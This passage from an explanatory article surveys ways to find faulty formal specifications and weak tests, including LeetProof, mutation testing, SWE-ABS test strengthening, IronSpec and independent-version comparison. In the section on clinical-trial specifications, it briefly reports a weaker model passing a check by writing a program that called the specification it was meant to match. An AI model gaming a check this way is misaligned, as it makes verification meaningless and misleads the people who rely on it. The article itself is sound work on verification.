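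LeetProof applies the technique to the specification instead. For each test case, it checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the known answer. It then looks for any other output that the postcondition accepts, trying random outputs first and then small variations on the known answer, such as adding a little to a number, turning true into false, or deleting an element from a list. This assumes each problem has only one right answer, which is true of most programming exercises.

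LeetProof's developers tested the published specifications in two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. People had curated VERINA's specifications by hand. The triangle specification that accepts an area of 999 comes from CLEVER, whose designers had set out to avoid specifications that allow vacuous solutions.

| Benchmark | Specifications | Too permissive | Wrong in another way | Fault in the reference program |
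|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| CLEVER | 161 | 16 | 1 (possibly) | 1 |

Testing on one laptop found all 18 of the CLEVER problems and 13 of the 16 in VERINA within a day; the 13 took nine minutes. The developers found the other three with Aristotle, an AI prover, which tried to prove each published specification equivalent to one that LeetProof had written. That took about eight hours, and a person had to inspect the cases where Aristotle failed. VERINA's authors have since dealt with 15 of their 16 problems, and CLEVER's authors have acknowledged all 18.

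LeetProof's own specifications did better than the published ones. LeetProof wrote specifications for 188 of the VERINA problems, and a judge model reviewed them. Seven faulty specifications got past the judge, and testing caught two of them. Of the other five, three were wrong and two added a requirement that the problem didn't state, such as a rule for breaking ties. The developers count all five in their 2.6% error rate, but they consider only the three to be genuine errors, since a program that meets either of the other two specifications is still correct.

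In all three genuine errors, the specification was too strict in unusual cases. The tests happened to include none of those cases, so they could not have found the errors. The error rate depends partly on the developers' judgment. Aristotle proved 150 of the specifications equivalent to the published ones, but for another 33 the developers inspected the differences and decided that LeetProof's version was correct or at least defensible.

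Checking these specifications cost much less than producing programs with proofs. The developers budgeted $1 per problem for the checks, and most problems used less than $0.20. On a separate set of 50 Leetcode problems, they budgeted $5 each for writing and proving a program. LeetProof finished 28 within that budget, compared with 17 for a simpler method, and Aristotle later completed 18 more of LeetProof's proofs. But most of these exercises have short solutions, and writing one without a proof would cost far less than $5, so this comparison doesn't establish that checking a specification costs less than solving the task.

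### Deliberate errors in a correct program

Mutation testing needs a complete solution. Suppose a correct program finds the second-largest number in a list by discarding every copy of the largest and returning the largest number left. The table shows the results when a tester makes small changes to this program and runs it on the list 5, 9, 2, 7.

| Change to the program | Result | Draft specification | Tightened specification |
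|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | accepts | accepts |
| Return the smallest of what is left | 2 | accepts | rejects |
| Discard nothing | 9 | rejects | rejects |
| Discard numbers at least as large as the largest | 7 | accepts | accepts |

The second row shows the fault in the draft. The last row is a false alarm, because no number is larger than the largest, so the changed program does the same thing as the original. No algorithm can recognize every change that leaves a program's behavior the same. When Ma and colleagues tested the specifications they had prepared for real software issues, the verifier rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered programs. The researchers didn't require it to reject all of them, because that would have ruled out sound specifications.

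A good score also depends on which errors the tester thought of. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compared errors invented by a language model with errors generated by fixed rules. In one set of Python tasks, about a fifth of the specifications that looked complete when tested against the model's errors turned out to be incomplete when the researchers added the rule-generated ones. The share was almost the same in a set of Java tasks when they started with the rule-generated errors and then added the model's.

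The same method can strengthen ordinary tests. Yu and colleagues made the plausible wrong patches for *SWE-ABS* by having a language model alter the human fix for each issue. Three models voted on whether each altered patch behaved differently from that fix. If a patch behaved differently but still passed the newly written tests, the system wrote another test to reject it. If a test rejected a patch that behaved the same, the system loosened the test.

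The strengthened tests lowered the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 percentage points, which moved it from first place to fifth. The wrong patches caused only part of such drops. Across 30 agents, scores fell by an average of 10.3 percentage points when a language model, given the human fix, wrote more tests. Adding tests for code that these tests didn't reach increased the average drop to 11.3 points, and also using the wrong patches increased it to 14.6.

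*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a typical gap in the original tests. A patch to the web framework Django changed the function that makes text safe to display on a page. The developers had tested that function but not a related one that turns web addresses into links, so an incomplete patch could pass.

Because the method starts from a correct patch, it can improve a benchmark but can't help with a new bug report.

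### Errors in verified systems

Formally verified systems can have faulty specifications too. Silva and colleagues report that researchers examining IronFleet, a verified distributed system, switched off the code that prevents a repeated request from running twice. The program still passed verification because the specification did not require this protection.

In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues looked for such faults systematically. They found ten specification errors in six verified systems, and the developers confirmed them.

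The simplest of their methods uses only the text of the specification, checking whether the postcondition mentions the input and restricts every part of the output. It would catch the sorting specification that requires only "in order", because that specification never mentions the input, but it would not catch the draft for the second-largest number. The method led to the discovery of five of the ten errors. Two were in an Amazon encryption library, whose specification was so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for any message and still pass verification.

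Goldweber and colleagues also wrote small proofs about particular values. For example, they would use the verifier to try to prove that the draft rejects 5 as the answer for 5, 9, 2, 7. If that failed, they would try to prove that the draft accepts 5, and success would confirm the fault. This method exposed three errors in the specification of a blockchain protocol called QBFT. The specification gave attackers too little freedom in one respect and too much in others, and the errors offset each other, so the proof of the whole system still passed.

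The third method makes small changes to the specification instead of the program. If the original proof still works with a stricter specification, the program does something that the original specification doesn't require. Someone then has to decide whether the specification should require it. Of the 61 stricter specifications that passed, 13 were false alarms.

This is better evidence than the exercises provide that checking can take much less work than building. For the two largest systems, the program and proof together were about 15,000 and 25,000 lines. Writing a thorough set of small proofs for their specifications took up to several days. In a verified file system new to the researchers, finding an error took one to two hours.

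However, most of that time went into understanding the system. Only the third method needs a finished program and proof. The others need someone who knows what the system should do. The researchers write that "human intuition is always the final oracle".

### Comparing independent versions

Another way to look for faults is to have two people or models write the specification separately, then compare the two versions. Suppose one writes the tightened version for the second-largest number, and the other writes that the result is the second number when the list is sorted from largest to smallest. For the list 5, 9, 2, 7, both accept only 7. For 9, 9, 4, the first accepts only 4 and the second accepts only 9. The comparison reveals an ambiguity in the request that neither author noticed, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers beforehand. It can't determine which version the person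 wanted, and it misses any mistake that both authors make.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tried this with the numerical conditions for joining clinical trials, such as age limits. One model wrote a specification from a trial's text, another wrote a program from the same text, and a verifier checked whether the specification and program agreed. When the same model wrote both, they agreed on 59.3% of 91 documents. Some disagreement was inevitable, because one set of instructions asked for a literal reading and the other asked for thresholds the text only implied.

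Agreement can also be uninformative. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. In a later run, a weaker model passed once by writing a program that called the specification it was supposed to match.

Shukla and colleagues found that the source of a property greatly affects which bugs it catches. They had Claude Opus 5 write two sets of property-based tests for 25 AI-built applications. It wrote the first set by starting from the requirements and then reading the code, and the second from the code alone. Of the 169 likely bugs an AI reviewer counted, both sets found 70, the first alone found 56 and the second alone found 43. The tests written from the code alone were good at exposing badly handled inputs, but they would usually miss a wrong rule that the code applied consistently.

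Another check is to compare the specification with the request itself. In *claimcheck* (2026), a language model restates the specification in plain English without seeing the request, and a second model call compares the restatement with the request. The model might restate the draft as "returns a number from the list that is smaller than some other number in it", which clearly does not match a request for the second-largest. But if the restatement were "returns the second-largest number", the comparison would not reveal the ambiguity about whether the second-largest number in 9, 9, 4 is 9 or 4.

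A person can choose between several versions of a specification without reading any formulas. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Distinguishing Test Batches for Specification Narrowing*, asked GPT-5.2 to formalize the rule "a professor cannot teach colleagues". It produced nine versions, six of which had different meanings. A colleague could be any other professor, for example, or only one who teaches the same course. Three concrete situations were enough to separate all six, if someone said whether each should be allowed.

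With $k$ yes-or-no answers, a person can distinguish at most $2^k$ versions. For $N$ versions that really differ, the smallest sufficient number of situations therefore satisfies

$$\lceil \log_2 N \rceil \le k \le N - 1.$$

For six versions, that means between three and five answers. But the answers only narrow down the versions on offer. If all of those are wrong, the answers may rule out every one or leave one that happens to match them in the situations tested.

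People seem to be better at this kind of question than at reading specifications. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that shows programmers concrete results on which candidate programs disagree. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The study was small and tested judgments of code rather than of specifications. The LessWrong post *how to solve secure program synthesis* suggests a similar tool for larger software that would generate varied behaviors and ask people which ones are good.

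### What someone still has to know

These methods weaken the objection because knowing a few right answers often takes much less work than solving the task in general. A person can point to the second-largest of four numbers without knowing how to program. An engineer who doesn't know how to design a cipher can still see that an encryption function shouldn't return the same byte for every message. In both cases, a computer can use this small amount of knowledge to show that a specification is wrong.

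These checks still require that knowledge. Mutation testing needs a complete solution, so it is most useful when the specification will later check other solutions. Searching for two outputs requires someone to know that only one can be right, and someone must still choose between two versions after comparing them. When nobody can judge a result without doing the work, as with the 1,000th prime, a computer may still find a contradiction or a missing condition. But a specification that consistently requires the wrong answer can pass all these checks.
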